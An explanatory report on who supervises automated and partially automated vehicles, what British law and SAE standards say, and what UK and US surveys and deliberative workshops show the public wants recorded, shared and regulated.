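# Public expectations and oversight of automated driving systems

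## Who supervises an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle does all the driving itself, at least in some conditions, without a person watching the road. Examples include a driverless taxi and a private car that handles motorway traffic jams while its owner reads. In a partially automated vehicle, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road and step in when needed. The two can look alike from the outside, but they differ in who is supposed to be paying attention, and so in who could prevent a crash when the system fails.

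The supervisor of an automated vehicle may be the person in the driving seat, staff in a remote office, or a company or regulator that studies records from a whole fleet. Their tasks depend on how much of the driving the system does.

### Where the driver's duty changes

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard with six levels. They turn on who performs the parts of driving that happen in real time: steering, controlling speed, detecting hazards and responding to them. (Choosing a destination does not count.) At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed but not both. The higher levels divide the work like this:

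| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting hazards and responding | Fallback when the system cannot continue | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The driver's duty changes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver has to watch both the road and the system, correct mistakes without waiting for an alert, and take over immediately when necessary. At Level 3, the person in the seat only has to be "receptive", which SAE International compares to noticing a telephone ring without having monitored the telephone. At Level 4, that person is a passenger with no duty to take over, and the system may delay their request to switch it off.

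Automation levels describe the roles that the manufacturer intends. A person who ignores the road while using a Level 2 feature is still the driver, so the level is not evidence that anyone is watching. No test of the finished car could reveal a feature's level, because the level depends on the design and the instructions to the user. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so a driver's duties may change several times during one trip.

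Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* draws the line in much the same place. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that relies on a watchful driver therefore fails the test, however capable its equipment is. As of June 2026, Part 1 of the Act, which contains the test, had not yet come into force.

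Up to Level 4, a system works only on the roads, in the weather, at the speeds and in the places its engineers designed it for. These conditions are known in standards as its operational design domain, which can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

When a Level 3 system is about to leave its operating conditions, or detects a fault in itself, it issues a takeover request, which signals that the person in the car must resume driving. This is called a "request to intervene" in SAE International's standard and a "transition demand" in the British Act. Under the standard, the system must then be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds". The Act doesn't set an exact time either. For vehicles that must be able to issue a transition demand, ministers must write requirements aimed at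 giving the person long enough to prepare and take control, keeping the vehicle safe in the meantime, and ensuring a safe outcome if nobody responds.

### What each supervisor can see and do

A driver who supervises partial automation can see the whole scene through the windscreen, can hear a siren, and has a brake pedal that works immediately. But the driver's attention may drift when the system seldom errs. The usual countermeasure is driver monitoring, in which the car uses sensors, usually a camera, to detect whether the driver is attentive and gives warnings if not. A driver in a Level 3 car has the same view and pedals but no duty to watch the road. The time to act may begin only with the takeover request, and it may be short.

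Remote staff work in one of two ways. In remote assistance, they advise the vehicle's software, which keeps control of the driving. For example, if the vehicle stops for an object in its lane, an assistant might look through the cameras, recognise an empty bag and instruct the system to proceed. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle and can overrule the system. The 2021 revision of the standard introduced both terms, and SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists them among the more important changes.

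Remote assistants and remote drivers see only what the sensors capture and the wireless link delivers. Remote assistance also starts late, because the system must first meet a situation it cannot manage. Somebody then has to answer, understand the scene and reply, and the standard sets no time limit for any of this. An assistant can therefore help a vehicle that has already stopped, but is unlikely to prevent a collision two seconds away. A remote driver could prevent one, but only while connected and watching.

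Companies and regulators study the records that many vehicles send as one set, called fleet data or telemetry. Some of this data may come from a crash recorder (event data recorder), which keeps a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. An automation recorder (data storage system for automated driving) logs when the system was on, when it issued a takeover request and when the driver overrode it. Analysts may also count near misses, events that almost became collisions. Checking safety after approval, while the vehicles are in use, is called in-service monitoring.

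*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop a single bad output, from longer-term oversight, which often works on aggregate data over days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm. Longer-term oversight is slower, but it can affect many vehicles at once. A company can retrain or redesign the system for every vehicle it runs. Under the British Act, the Secretary of State may suspend an authorisation, which can cover all vehicles of a type, while still inquiring into a suspected failure. The suspension can take effect as soon as the notice is issued. Almost all of the delay in longer-term oversight comes from finding out that something is wrong.

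### Four conditions for effective oversight

None of this settles whether a given supervisor is effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identifies four conditions for a person to be able to do this.

- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A broken stop button gives nobody any power, and neither does a post in which colleagues ignore the supervisor by default.
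- **Epistemic access.** The person has enough information to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it through, which takes sustained attention. The paper's example of failure comes from this very field: a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
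- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests suitable weight.

Effective supervision requires all four conditions, so a perfect video feed is not enough if the supervisor has no way to stop the vehicle. On this account, a supervisor who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective.

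The argument is conceptual, which limits what it can prove. Sterz and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people catch automated systems' errors at all. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much a particular setting requires, which a regulator would have to decide. Still, the conditions help identify where an arrangement fails.

Supervision can also fail when there are too many cases to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check the grades an AI system had given to 82 exam answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Checking exam grades differs from supervising vehicles, but a fleet supervisor also has many cases to watch, which suggests that they need help choosing where to look.

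### A street that firefighters have closed

Suppose a vehicle turns into a street where firefighters are working. A hose lies across the road, and a firefighter is waving traffic back.

In a partially automated car, the driver can see a firefighter's wave, understand it and brake, and most drivers would want to avoid running over a fire hose. But this depends on the driver having the self-control to keep watching the road.

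At Level 3, the person in the seat may instead lack information. They may be alert and willing to act but absorbed in a film, and learn of the fire only from a takeover request. If the system detects the closure, the handover can go as the standard intends. SAE International illustrates such a handover with a similar scene, in which emergency crews reroute traffic after a crash. But the system may mistake the hose for a road marking and issue no request. Level 3 requires the person to be receptive to takeover requests and evident vehicle faults, but not to notice a hose on the road.

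If nobody is in the driver's seat, the vehicle might stop and call for remote assistance. The assistant sees the hose on a screen and proposes another path. The assistant's control is indirect because the software still has to drive that path. If it cannot reverse out of the street, somebody must drive the vehicle remotely or go and collect it. The assistant may also be unable to hear what the firefighter is shouting. As at Level 3, a system that does not detect the closure does not call anyone.

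An operator could close the gap by having staff watch every vehicle all the time, but that would bring back the dull job of constant monitoring. In Britain it would also raise a legal difficulty, because a vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously while someone is monitoring it ready to intervene immediately, and the definition does not require that person to be in the car.

A fleet analyst cannot help on this street, but may discover a week later that vehicles have been driving over hoses in several cities, which no driver or remote assistant was in a position to know. This is possible only if someone decided beforehand to log such events, because a crash recorder may not register a vehicle crossing a hose without a collision. A company's analysts also have a conflict of interest, since they work for a business that earns money by keeping its vehicles on the road. A regulator does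 not have that conflict but largely depends on data from the company.

Oversight must therefore be designed so that people can learn about a failure even if the failing system does not detect it. A telephone line for firefighters to reach the operator would be a start, and SAE International already lists dealing with emergency responders among the functions of running a driverless fleet.

### Who answers for a failure

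Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour and comparing it with a benchmark. Intervention means acting on a risk that monitoring reveals, from correcting one manoeuvre to redesigning the system. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for compensation.

A company whose vehicle blocked a fire engine might owe the city an explanation without having broken any law. British law calls a person in the vehicle who could take control of it, but is not controlling it, a user-in-charge. Under *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) of the Act, that person is generally not criminally liable for the way the vehicle drives itself, but the immunity normally ends when the transition period for responding to a takeover request runs out. The user-in-charge can then be liable even without having understood why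 there is a hose in the road or a firefighter waving. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and a transition period that is too short would do that.

In Britain, the Act requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and this is the benchmark for monitoring them. The standard is higher than that of the average driver because, as the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) explains, the average includes skilled drivers who are not always careful, as well as distracted and drunk ones. The consultation proposes a level equivalent to careful and competent driving, not a higher one, partly because a draft United Nations regulation uses nearly the same words. The phrase has no numerical definition. It is fairly easy to apply to one manoeuvre (a careful driver stops before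 the hose) but much harder to apply to a crash rate, since crash statistics usually cover all drivers, including careless ones.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Surveys of public expectations can show how many people want companies to record or share particular information, but respondents may know little about the systems. Workshops that brief people and let them debate show the reasons for their views and whether those views change with new information, but the groups are small and the results depend heavily on the briefing. People compare the oversight of automated vehicles with driving tests, vehicle inspection, aviation and crash recorders. The rules and records of these systems can show what a working arrangement looks like, but not that it would work for software. Experiments on blame vary one detail of a crash story and measure how people's judgements change. They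 can show that the detail caused the change, but only in reactions to a story.

Public opinion cannot establish whether supervision works. Studies of drivers measure where people look and how fast they respond, but often over shorter periods than the months in which habits form. Records of driverless services include only the failures that somebody noticed and reported, though some of these are failures that no experimenter would have invented. Regulators can use fleet statistics to work out how much driving it takes to distinguish a difference in crash rates from luck, but no amount of driving data can determine how safe is safe enough.

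## What surveys show people want recorded, shared and regulated

Two British projects have surveyed the public about oversight of automated vehicles. Surveys on the subject usually ask whether people would ride in one. *I can do anything with my AV data* (Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues, 2024) reports how 317 UK road users answered the RoAD (Responsible AV Data) project's questions about data recorders. In *Driverless Futures?* (2022), Tennant, Stares and colleagues surveyed 4,860 members of the UK public about regulation, human control and collisions. They also put nearly the same questions to 1,890 people in the United States and gave a shorter version to 80 developers, researchers and interested observers, whom they loosely call experts.

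The answers date from late 2021 and 2022, when few respondents had encountered an automated vehicle. The US sample included 152 residents of the Arizona county around Phoenix, where companies had run self-driving vehicles on the streets for several years, but only three of these residents had used one. Most respondents therefore had to imagine the vehicles they were asked about, and their views may have changed since.

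### What people want a vehicle to record

Pattinson and colleagues began with what people already knew. About 80% were aware that automated vehicles may record their location, and between 62% and 69% that they may film the road outside, but only 38% knew about recording inside the vehicle. (The article's main text and appendix disagree on several of these figures. The widest gap concerns data on which doors opened and which seats were in use, which either 33% or 49.5% knew about.)

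Most respondents (89%) wanted vehicles to log when and where the self-driving system was on. Support was lower for recording other road users' behaviour (83%), the physical state of the occupants, such as whether they were asleep or drunk (72%), the use of entertainment systems (66%), and people on the pavement, including children (63%). Most opposed recording conversations in the car (79%) and video of the interior (56%).

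Some of these wishes are hard to combine because driver monitoring usually relies on a camera in the cabin. The vehicle could store only the system's conclusion (for example, that the driver's eyes were closed for four seconds) and discard the images. That would suit both majorities, but investigators could no longer check whether the conclusion was right.

People were more willing to accept recording that they controlled. While 80% would not be happy to travel in a car that could record their conversation at any time, 64% would accept one that did so only at their request. Recording on request would be of little help to crash investigators, since passengers are unlikely to ask for it just before a crash.

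Pattinson and colleagues point out that United Nations vehicle regulations do not require crash and automation recorders to store video or location. Most respondents therefore want more recorded than the rules require, at least about what happens outside the vehicle.

### Who may use the records

In the RoAD survey, 95% of respondents agreed that vehicles should record data that insurers can use to investigate accidents. Agreement was 94% for police investigating an incident that involved the vehicle, 87% for an independent third party such as a safety assurance body, and 75% for police investigating unrelated crimes. Most respondents (74%) opposed recording for commercial purposes such as advertising.

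Fewer people supported handing over all of the data than supported recording it. After an incident such as a crash, 87% would give all of the vehicle's data to the police, 82% to lawyers for the people involved, 73% to insurers, 71% to an independent accident investigator, 63% to anyone involved in the incident, and 58% to the manufacturer. At least 22% of respondents must therefore have wanted insurers to have usable evidence without wanting them to have all of the data. A rule based on the 95% alone could easily require more sharing than people wanted.

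Only 40% of respondents would give the Department for Transport all the data, and 33% were opposed. The objection seems to be mainly to sharing identifiable data, since 79% would let the government have anonymised data. The article says this was on condition that the driver agreed, but the question printed in its appendix contains no such condition. If drivers could opt out, there would be gaps in the fleet data that the regulator needs for in-service monitoring. With or without that condition, the answers favour routinely sending regulators anonymised data and reserving identifiable records for investigating particular incidents.

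Only 27% of respondents would let third parties use all of a vehicle's data for marketing, even if the driver knew and explicitly agreed, while 66% would allow it for aggregated and anonymised data. Pattinson and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily feel protected by data protection law or by a contract that asks for their permission. If so, legally limiting the uses of crash and safety data would reassure people more than another consent form.

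Tennant and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 978 of their UK respondents about the cameras and sensors on vehicles. Clear majorities wanted companies to anonymise footage of other road users and to share new information about hazards and maps with one another. Yet 50% also favoured using the data to prosecute people who break the rules of the road, which would be impossible if nobody could be identified. Tennant and colleagues suggest that annoyance at other people's driving may explain this. Respondents may also have had different situations in mind, with anonymity as the rule and identification only for offenders. Such a system could work, but someone would have to hold the key that links footage to people, and the survey did not ask respondents who that should be.

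### Reporting near misses

For the RoAD survey, a near miss was an incident with an automated vehicle that caused no harm but could have harmed people or property. Most respondents wanted information about such events to go beyond the manufacturer:

| Who should receive near-miss data | Periodic summary | All the data |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or operator | 89% | 84% |
| Independent safety body | 78% | 69% |
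| Anyone involved in the event | – | 50% |

The public thus sees a cyclist whom a vehicle almost hit as having a weaker claim to the records than the person riding in it. Pattinson and colleagues do not explain why. Respondents may have worried that strangers would obtain data on the occupants. A report with the personal details removed could avoid this.

The figures support giving an independent body regular summaries of near misses and the right to request the underlying records. They don't show what the summaries should include. An event that "could have caused harm" might be a swerve that saved a child's life or slightly late braking in a car park, so a company that chose the definition would largely determine how many near misses it reported.

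People wanted records more to learn from incidents than to punish anyone. Of those surveyed, 86% said trust in automated vehicles depends on being able to investigate the causes of an incident, 85% on ensuring that mistakes do not happen again, 81% on finding someone responsible, and 63% on ensuring the right punishment. But only 50% thought that recording devices would increase trust. A recorder by itself doesn't prevent repeated mistakes, so people may reasonably wait to see what companies and investigators do with the data.

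### Who should regulate and investigate

In the RoAD survey, 80% of respondents wanted an independent body to investigate accidents with automated vehicles, and 80% wanted one to regulate the data. The idea is popular, but few people are likely to object to the word "independent", and the questions did not specify who would appoint the body or pay for it. Fewer respondents supported giving all the data after a crash to this body than to the police.

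Most respondents to the Driverless Futures surveys also supported regulation. In the UK, 81% agreed that there should be international standards for self-driving vehicles, and 73% agreed that national governments should regulate them. In the US, Tennant and colleagues found smaller majorities for international standards (68%) and federal regulation (65%).

Yet most respondents, 57% in the UK and 58% in the US, had little or no confidence in national governments to make decisions about introducing and regulating the technology. More had confidence in the companies, with 51% in the UK and 60% in the US reporting medium or high confidence, even though 40% in each country said they did not trust those companies to make sure the vehicles are safe. Tennant and colleagues call the US figure surprising. One possible explanation is that respondents thought of competence when asked about "confidence"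 and of motives when asked about "trust". A respondent could believe that a company understands its vehicles better than the government does and still expect it to cut corners.

In the UK, 41% of respondents agreed that the technology companies "that understand them" should regulate self-driving vehicles. Of these, 73% also wanted national governments to regulate, so most were not asking for self-regulation. In the US, 51% agreed, and only 55% of those also wanted a role for the federal government, so more Americans may have had self-regulation in mind.

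People also want a say in whether companies introduce the vehicles at all. In the UK, 66% agreed that companies should do so only with the support of a clear majority of the public, as did 60% in the US. (The report on experts gives 76% and 70% for the same statement, without explaining the difference.) There is little evidence that this demand comes simply from opponents trying to block the technology. In the UK, believing that the technology should be developed had a correlation of only −0.164 with demanding majority support, on a scale from −1 to +1, and −0.522 with distrusting the companies. Many people who like the technology evidently want the public to approve it first. They may not want the public to work out the details, though, since only 26% of UK respondents had confidence in the public as a decision-maker.

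It is less clear how much people care about regulation when nobody brings it up. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* (Stares, 2024) analyses what survey respondents wrote before they reached the detailed questions. They were asked what first came to mind about self-driving vehicles, and why companies should or should not develop them. Their answers averaged 27 words per person and dwelt on hopes and, more often, worries about safety. Only a few UK respondents called for regulation, and US respondents hardly mentioned it. Perhaps many people support regulation, but not very strongly. Or they may take it for granted that vehicles are regulated, as they do with lifts and medicines, and see no need to say so.

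### Collisions and human control

Tennant and colleagues asked 992 people, about a fifth of the UK sample, what should happen after a self-driving vehicle is in a collision. Of these, 92% said that investigators must get all the data, 82% would keep the vehicle off the road until the investigation was complete, and 69% would let an independent regulator ban every vehicle of the same type until then. The US figures were 90%, 72% and 56%.

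Britain's Automated Vehicles Act already allows a suspension of this kind. But the survey statement did not specify how serious the collision had to be. A large fleet will have minor bumps all the time, many of them caused by other drivers, and a regulator who suspended the type after each one would never let it back on the road. Tennant and colleagues call for research on collisions of different severity. Until that is done, the 69% figure supports giving a regulator the power to suspend a type but offers little guidance on when to use it.

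Only 12% of respondents in the UK and 14% in the US thought that occupants should be free to leave after a collision because they had not been driving. Most (71% in the UK and 65% in the US) wanted occupants to have the same responsibilities as people in a conventional vehicle. The question was introduced with the duty to stop and exchange details, so respondents may have meant that duty rather than guilt for the crash. Their answers therefore do not necessarily conflict with the immunity that British law gives a user-in-charge.

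Many people also want a way to take control. In the UK, 81% of drivers wanted to be able to take over, and 79% of non-drivers wanted someone in the vehicle who could. The US figures were 87% and 72%. But 69% in the UK and 64% in the US worried that people riding in the vehicle could not react fast enough if it asked them to take control. Fewer than one in five in either country agreed that the vehicle should always drive itself without needing or allowing human intervention.

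These views are compatible if people see taking over as an option rather than a duty. The wording for drivers in the version given to experts suggests this, since it refers to taking over if "I felt I could handle the situation more safely". Designers could provide that option with a working brake pedal or a stop button, while making sure that the vehicle is safe if nobody intervenes. Approving a vehicle that relies on its occupant to intervene would raise the worry that most respondents expressed.

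The surveys barely cover supervision by remote staff. Pattinson and colleagues asked whether people would be happy to travel in a car that a third-party operator could monitor and take over in an emergency, but they do not report the answers in their article. The answers would have been useful because driverless taxis have nobody in the driving seat to take over.

### Where experts and the public part

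Experts and the public largely agree about investigations but not about the rules for everyday driving. The table gives the share of each group that agreed with each statement.

| Statement | UK public | US public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators must get all data after a collision | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| Companies must be able to explain their vehicles' actions | 91% | 89% | 75% |
| It must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself | 86% | 79% | 46% |
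| Occupants should have the same responsibilities after a collision as in a conventional vehicle | 71% | 65% | 30% |
| A regulator may ban all vehicles of a type during an investigation | 69% | 56% | 42% |
| The companies that understand the vehicles should regulate them | 41% | 51% | 11% |
| Vehicles may break the formal rules of the road in some situations | 17% | 28% | 57% |

The experts were much more opposed to self-regulation than the public was, and 77% rejected it. But they were less willing to let the public decide. Of those who worked on the technology, 69% opposed making its introduction depend on majority support.

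Experts also set a lower standard of safety than the public does. Some argued in interviews that even a marginal gain in safety would justify using the technology, and Tennant and colleagues suggest that experts may fear a very high standard would delay it. Among the public, 61% in the UK and 62% in the US said that self-driving vehicles should be much safer than the safest human driver, or should never cause a serious collision. Britain's legal standard of careful and competent driving is well below that, so a vehicle could meet it and still disappoint most of the public.

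The disagreement about rule-breaking affects how vehicles should be monitored. If a vehicle crossed a solid white line to get round a fallen tree, most of the experts would allow it in principle, but many members of the public would see a machine breaking the law, although 42% of UK respondents accepted that human drivers sometimes need to break the rules. Counting every breach as a failure would follow the public's wish but penalise some sensible driving. Recording each breach with the reason for it would be better, and would also fit the demand that companies explain what their vehicles do.

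Most of the public also wants automated vehicles to be clearly labelled, but only 46% of experts agreed. (The UK and US reports also state that 61% of experts reject labelling, which cannot be right if 46% agree with it.) A label would also help firefighters or police officers who need to know whether anyone in the car is driving.

The expert figures warrant caution. Of the 80 people surveyed, 32 came through two Reddit groups, about nine in ten were men, and only 37 said they were involved in developing the technology. Overall, they were about as enthusiastic about self-driving vehicles as the most technologically optimistic tenth of men in the public samples. The gap between experts and the public may therefore reflect enthusiasm as much as knowledge. Tennant and colleagues doubt that more information would close the gap, though a single survey of each group cannot test that.

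### How wording, sponsor and panel affect the answers

Respondents can agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable by itself. In the RoAD survey, 85% agreed that manufacturers should have only aggregated or anonymised data for improving their vehicles, and 34% agreed that they should have all of the data. At least 19% must have agreed with both, although the two policies are incompatible. Some people were probably agreeing that companies should improve their vehicles and paying less attention to the data. The same habit may inflate other results in both projects, because most of the questions were statements to agree or disagree with.

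People respond more favorably to general questions about self-driving technology than to concrete ones. In the UK, 52% of the public said companies should develop the technology, but only 24% would feel comfortable riding in a vehicle that used it. Campaigners on either side could accurately quote only the figure that supports their position.

Earlier questions in a survey can also affect answers. Tennant and colleagues asked one group of UK respondents to think through three ambiguous scenes at a zebra crossing, such as an adult standing beside it and looking at a phone. Afterwards, 58% of this group thought self-driving vehicles would struggle with the variety of pedestrian behaviour there, and 21% thought they would cope. Another group saw a picture of people crossing a residential street, and 44% said the vehicles would be smart enough to deal with it, while 20% disagreed. The situations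 differ, so wording cannot explain the whole gap, but Tennant and colleagues suspect the earlier questions led the first group to think about communication between people.

Sponsors can influence a survey through the choice of questions. The 2021 UK survey is the latest in a series that began in 2015. The tyre company Goodyear paid for the first two rounds, universities funded the next two, and a public research council funded the 2021 project. In 2015, respondents read in the introduction that making cars fully autonomous "will be the next step", but the wording later became "could be". The answer scale also changed, from four options with no middle one to seven and then to five. A shift in reported comfort over the years could come from any of these changes or from a real change of opinion. Isolating the sponsor's effect would take an experiment giving different people the same questions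 under different sponsors' names.

Both projects recruited people online through companies that reward them for taking surveys, Prolific for RoAD and Qualtrics for Driverless Futures. The Driverless Futures team set quotas for age and gender and removed 901 UK respondents, 16% of the original sample, for problems such as giving nonsense answers or finishing implausibly fast. These steps improve the data but don't make the sample random. People who are very protective of their privacy are probably less likely to join a paid survey panel, so the RoAD survey may understate opposition to recording.

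If the RoAD respondents had been a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. That would be small enough to be sure that most people want crash data recorded, but too large to tell whether more than a slim majority would object to a camera in the cabin. Pattinson and colleagues say that a larger and more representative sample would have to confirm their findings.

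### What people would give up

Neither project shows how people weigh safety against privacy and cost. In the RoAD survey, 75% thought that recording devices would make self-driving cars safer, while 70% saw them as a threat to privacy and 81% as a new target for cyber attacks. At least 45% of respondents therefore believed both that recorders improve safety and that they threaten privacy. Some of these people might accept a cabin camera if it prevented one death a year in Britain, and others only if it prevented a thousand, but the survey results don't distinguish between them.

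Two questions in the UK Driverless Futures survey asked about sharing personal data in return for a specific benefit. In one, the operator could make a trip cheaper by showing advertisements based on the rider's browsing history and other personal data, and 56% opposed sharing this data. In the other, riders would share their health data so that the vehicle could report if they fell sick and perhaps drive them to hospital. More people opposed this than supported it.

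That seems inconsistent with the 72% in the RoAD survey who wanted vehicles to record whether occupants were asleep, drunk or drugged. The two surveys used different samples, but the questions may explain more, since people are more willing to have a drunk person in another car recorded than to hand over their own medical history. Designers of driver monitoring should therefore expect more resistance from actual occupants than the general question suggests, and should collect no more data about the body than safety requires.

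The demand for very safe vehicles has the same weakness. Respondents could ask for vehicles that never cause a serious collision without being told that this might mean waiting another twenty years, paying more for each journey, or keeping human drivers who crash more often. Those who chose that answer may have been stating an ideal rather than a condition for approval.

A choice experiment could give better evidence. Respondents would choose between two complete arrangements, such as a cheaper ride with no interior camera and slower crash investigations, or a more expensive one with a camera whose footage only an independent investigator could open. Researchers could vary the price, the recording and the expected number of injuries across many pairs to estimate how much of one thing people would give up for another. The estimates would still depend on whether respondents understood the choices,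 so the experiment would need to explain clearly what each camera and recorder can do.

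## What people ask for after briefing and discussion

Surveys mostly capture first reactions to automated vehicles. In a deliberative workshop, a small group of people spends hours or days learning about a subject, questioning specialists and discussing trade-offs before saying what they want. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) says these workshops are meant to help people reach informed views on complex issues.

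Some respondents to the RoAD survey agreed with two incompatible rules on manufacturers' data, and nobody could ask them which they meant. Workshops also let facilitators and other participants ask about such contradictions. But notes of a discussion often don't record who held which view, so workshops are a poor way to count opinions.

### Six workshops on careful and competent driving

The most detailed evidence on oversight comes from the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles based on the "careful and competent" standard. The department wanted to know what the public makes of "careful and competent" and how people would expect companies to prove that a vehicle meets the standard.

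It commissioned DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research to run the study. They recruited people from Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling, and the villages around Acle in rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers from each place attended separate workshops, which let non-drivers talk about drivers without any present. Of the 84 participants, 45 drove and 39 did not. Rural non-drivers, who may be among those with the most to gain from automated vehicles, were the smallest group. Only 11 came, partly because the journey to the venue in Norwich put people off.

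Participants first talked about using the roads, then watched a video about automated vehicles and questioned an expert. After an introduction to the "careful and competent" standard, they sorted cards describing road scenarios, worked through a journey to hospital, and sorted kinds of evidence that a vehicle is safe. They also filled in online surveys roughly a week before and after the workshop.

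### Why support for the standard rose

The share of participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been undecided. "Not sure" answers fell from 44.8% to 16.7%, while "no" answers fell only from 17.2% to 10.7%. Agreement that the same standard can apply to human drivers and automated vehicles rose from about 55% to 89%.

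People's support for the "careful and competent" driving standard depended on how the facilitators explained it. The phrase alone gave little idea of how high the standard is. One Stirling non-driver thought half of drivers meet it, while others placed it at the level of the best 5%. The facilitators then showed a graph that put careful and competent driving well above average. Support grew once people understood this, and the researchers conclude that people accepted the standard only on the understanding that it was well above average.

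The graph may have set expectations too high. The researchers recommend describing the benchmark as equivalent to "only the standard of the very best drivers". But the Department for Transport describes careful and competent driving as the legal benchmark for judging whether a human is driving safely. If only the very best drivers met it, most people would legally be driving unsafely. Some of the 72.6% may have approved a stricter standard than the one ministers will apply.

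Others were never convinced. A Stirling driver complained that 15 people had 15 opinions about what the phrase meant. Some rural drivers preferred "safe and competent", because they thought safety was easier to measure than care. One rural non-driver did not want the standard based on humans at all. A Leicester non-driver, by contrast, argued that people forgive human drivers the occasional accident and should give automated cars the same chance.

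When the facilitators presented a road incident, participants rarely accepted any excuse and usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. A regulator that clears a vehicle after a crash should expect the same reaction. It would need to explain what such a driver could have seen and done in the time available, rather than just state that the vehicle met the standard.

Casualty figures did not settle disagreements about how safely people drive. Most drivers in all three places thought that the majority of British drivers are careful and competent, but none of the Leicester non-drivers did. When the groups saw how many people are killed or seriously injured on the roads, those who trusted drivers thought the number was proportionate to the amount of driving, and those who distrusted them thought it was high. A few rural non-drivers changed their minds after connecting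 the figures with frequent crashes on a local road. Figures on automated vehicles could easily divide people in the same way unless the regulator publishes them with the distance driven and a fair comparison with human drivers.

### Safety as a way of driving

Participants described safe driving mainly as behaviour: anticipating hazards, following the rules, paying attention and being considerate. They did not naturally connect "careful and competent" with casualty rates. Urban drivers agreed that completing a journey without incident is not enough if the driver breaks rules on the way.

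Drivers tended to mention predictability and good communication, such as acknowledging others at a junction. Non-drivers talked more about phones, speeding, angry drivers and cars on pavements. Rural participants wanted vehicles to recognise horses and farm machinery and to reverse along single-track lanes. Many also expected automated vehicles to do things people cannot, such as looking in every direction at once or obeying a road sign hidden from view.

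Some of these expectations conflict. Rural non-drivers wanted vehicles to follow the Highway Code very closely, except to avoid an accident. Rural drivers wanted the vehicles to cross road markings when necessary to manoeuvre safely, and feared that rigid rule-following would provoke impatient people into dangerous driving. The two groups would therefore interpret a count of rule breaches differently.

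The researchers recommend that the safety principles specify the required behaviour and treat safety outcomes as its result. Behaviour is easier to monitor because a vehicle's speed past a cyclist can be measured on every trip, while serious crashes are rare. But courteous driving is weak evidence that a vehicle can detect hazards. It might signal properly and keep its distance, yet still fail to detect a pedestrian at night. Monitoring should therefore cover both behaviour and harm, using behaviour measures that predict harm. Qualities such as "common sense" and "intuition", which several participants also wanted, are harder to measure.

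The government published the study on 17 June 2026, the same day it began consulting on a draft statement of safety principles. The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists the ten draft principles, most of which describe behaviour, such as responding to hazards early and being considerate around pedestrians and cyclists. The technology industry association techUK supports this approach in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* and welcomes the absence of numerical targets. Participants who found the benchmark vague may be less pleased, because they had asked for concrete, measurable criteria and could object to "considerate" on much the same grounds as "careful".

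### Who should vouch for the vehicles

Nobody in the six workshops suggested that companies should set their own standards or assess themselves. Many participants objected to manufacturers' involvement without being prompted. Leicester non-drivers said they would distrust safety information that came directly from the companies, which had a strong commercial reason to hurry. In the survey afterwards, participants chose the one type of information they would trust most to show that a vehicle is safe:

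| Type of information | Participants (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Real-world outcomes, such as collision and injury data | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent human driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare situations | 8 |
| Explanations of how the system works and handles risk | 6 |
| Personal or public experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

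Certification was the clear favourite, but 49 people did not choose it. The three options that show performance directly (real-world outcomes, comparison with a human, and difficult situations) were chosen 35 times in total. The options overlap, since a certifier has to examine crash data and test results before certifying a system. People who chose certification may have wanted someone competent to read that evidence for them.

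Others wanted to see the evidence for themselves. The Leicester groups asked for all of it, and participants said its availability would build trust even if they did not look at everything. Video of difficult situations was popular. Video can show how a vehicle handles a particular scene, but not how often the vehicle fails, and whoever selects the clips can leave the failures out. Rural non-drivers saw this problem and asked for footage from several sources besides the service provider. A regulator could go further by selecting the clips itself from the full record, including failures.

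People also disagreed about where the evidence should come from. Some urban drivers found experience in other countries convincing, while rural participants wanted proof that the vehicles could cope with roads around Norwich. The draft principles are closer to the rural view, because they require any comparison with human drivers to use data that comes from comparable places and circumstances and is sufficiently representative of Great Britain. A good record on wide American streets would therefore need careful adjustment before it could be strong evidence for how the vehicles would perform on Norfolk lanes.

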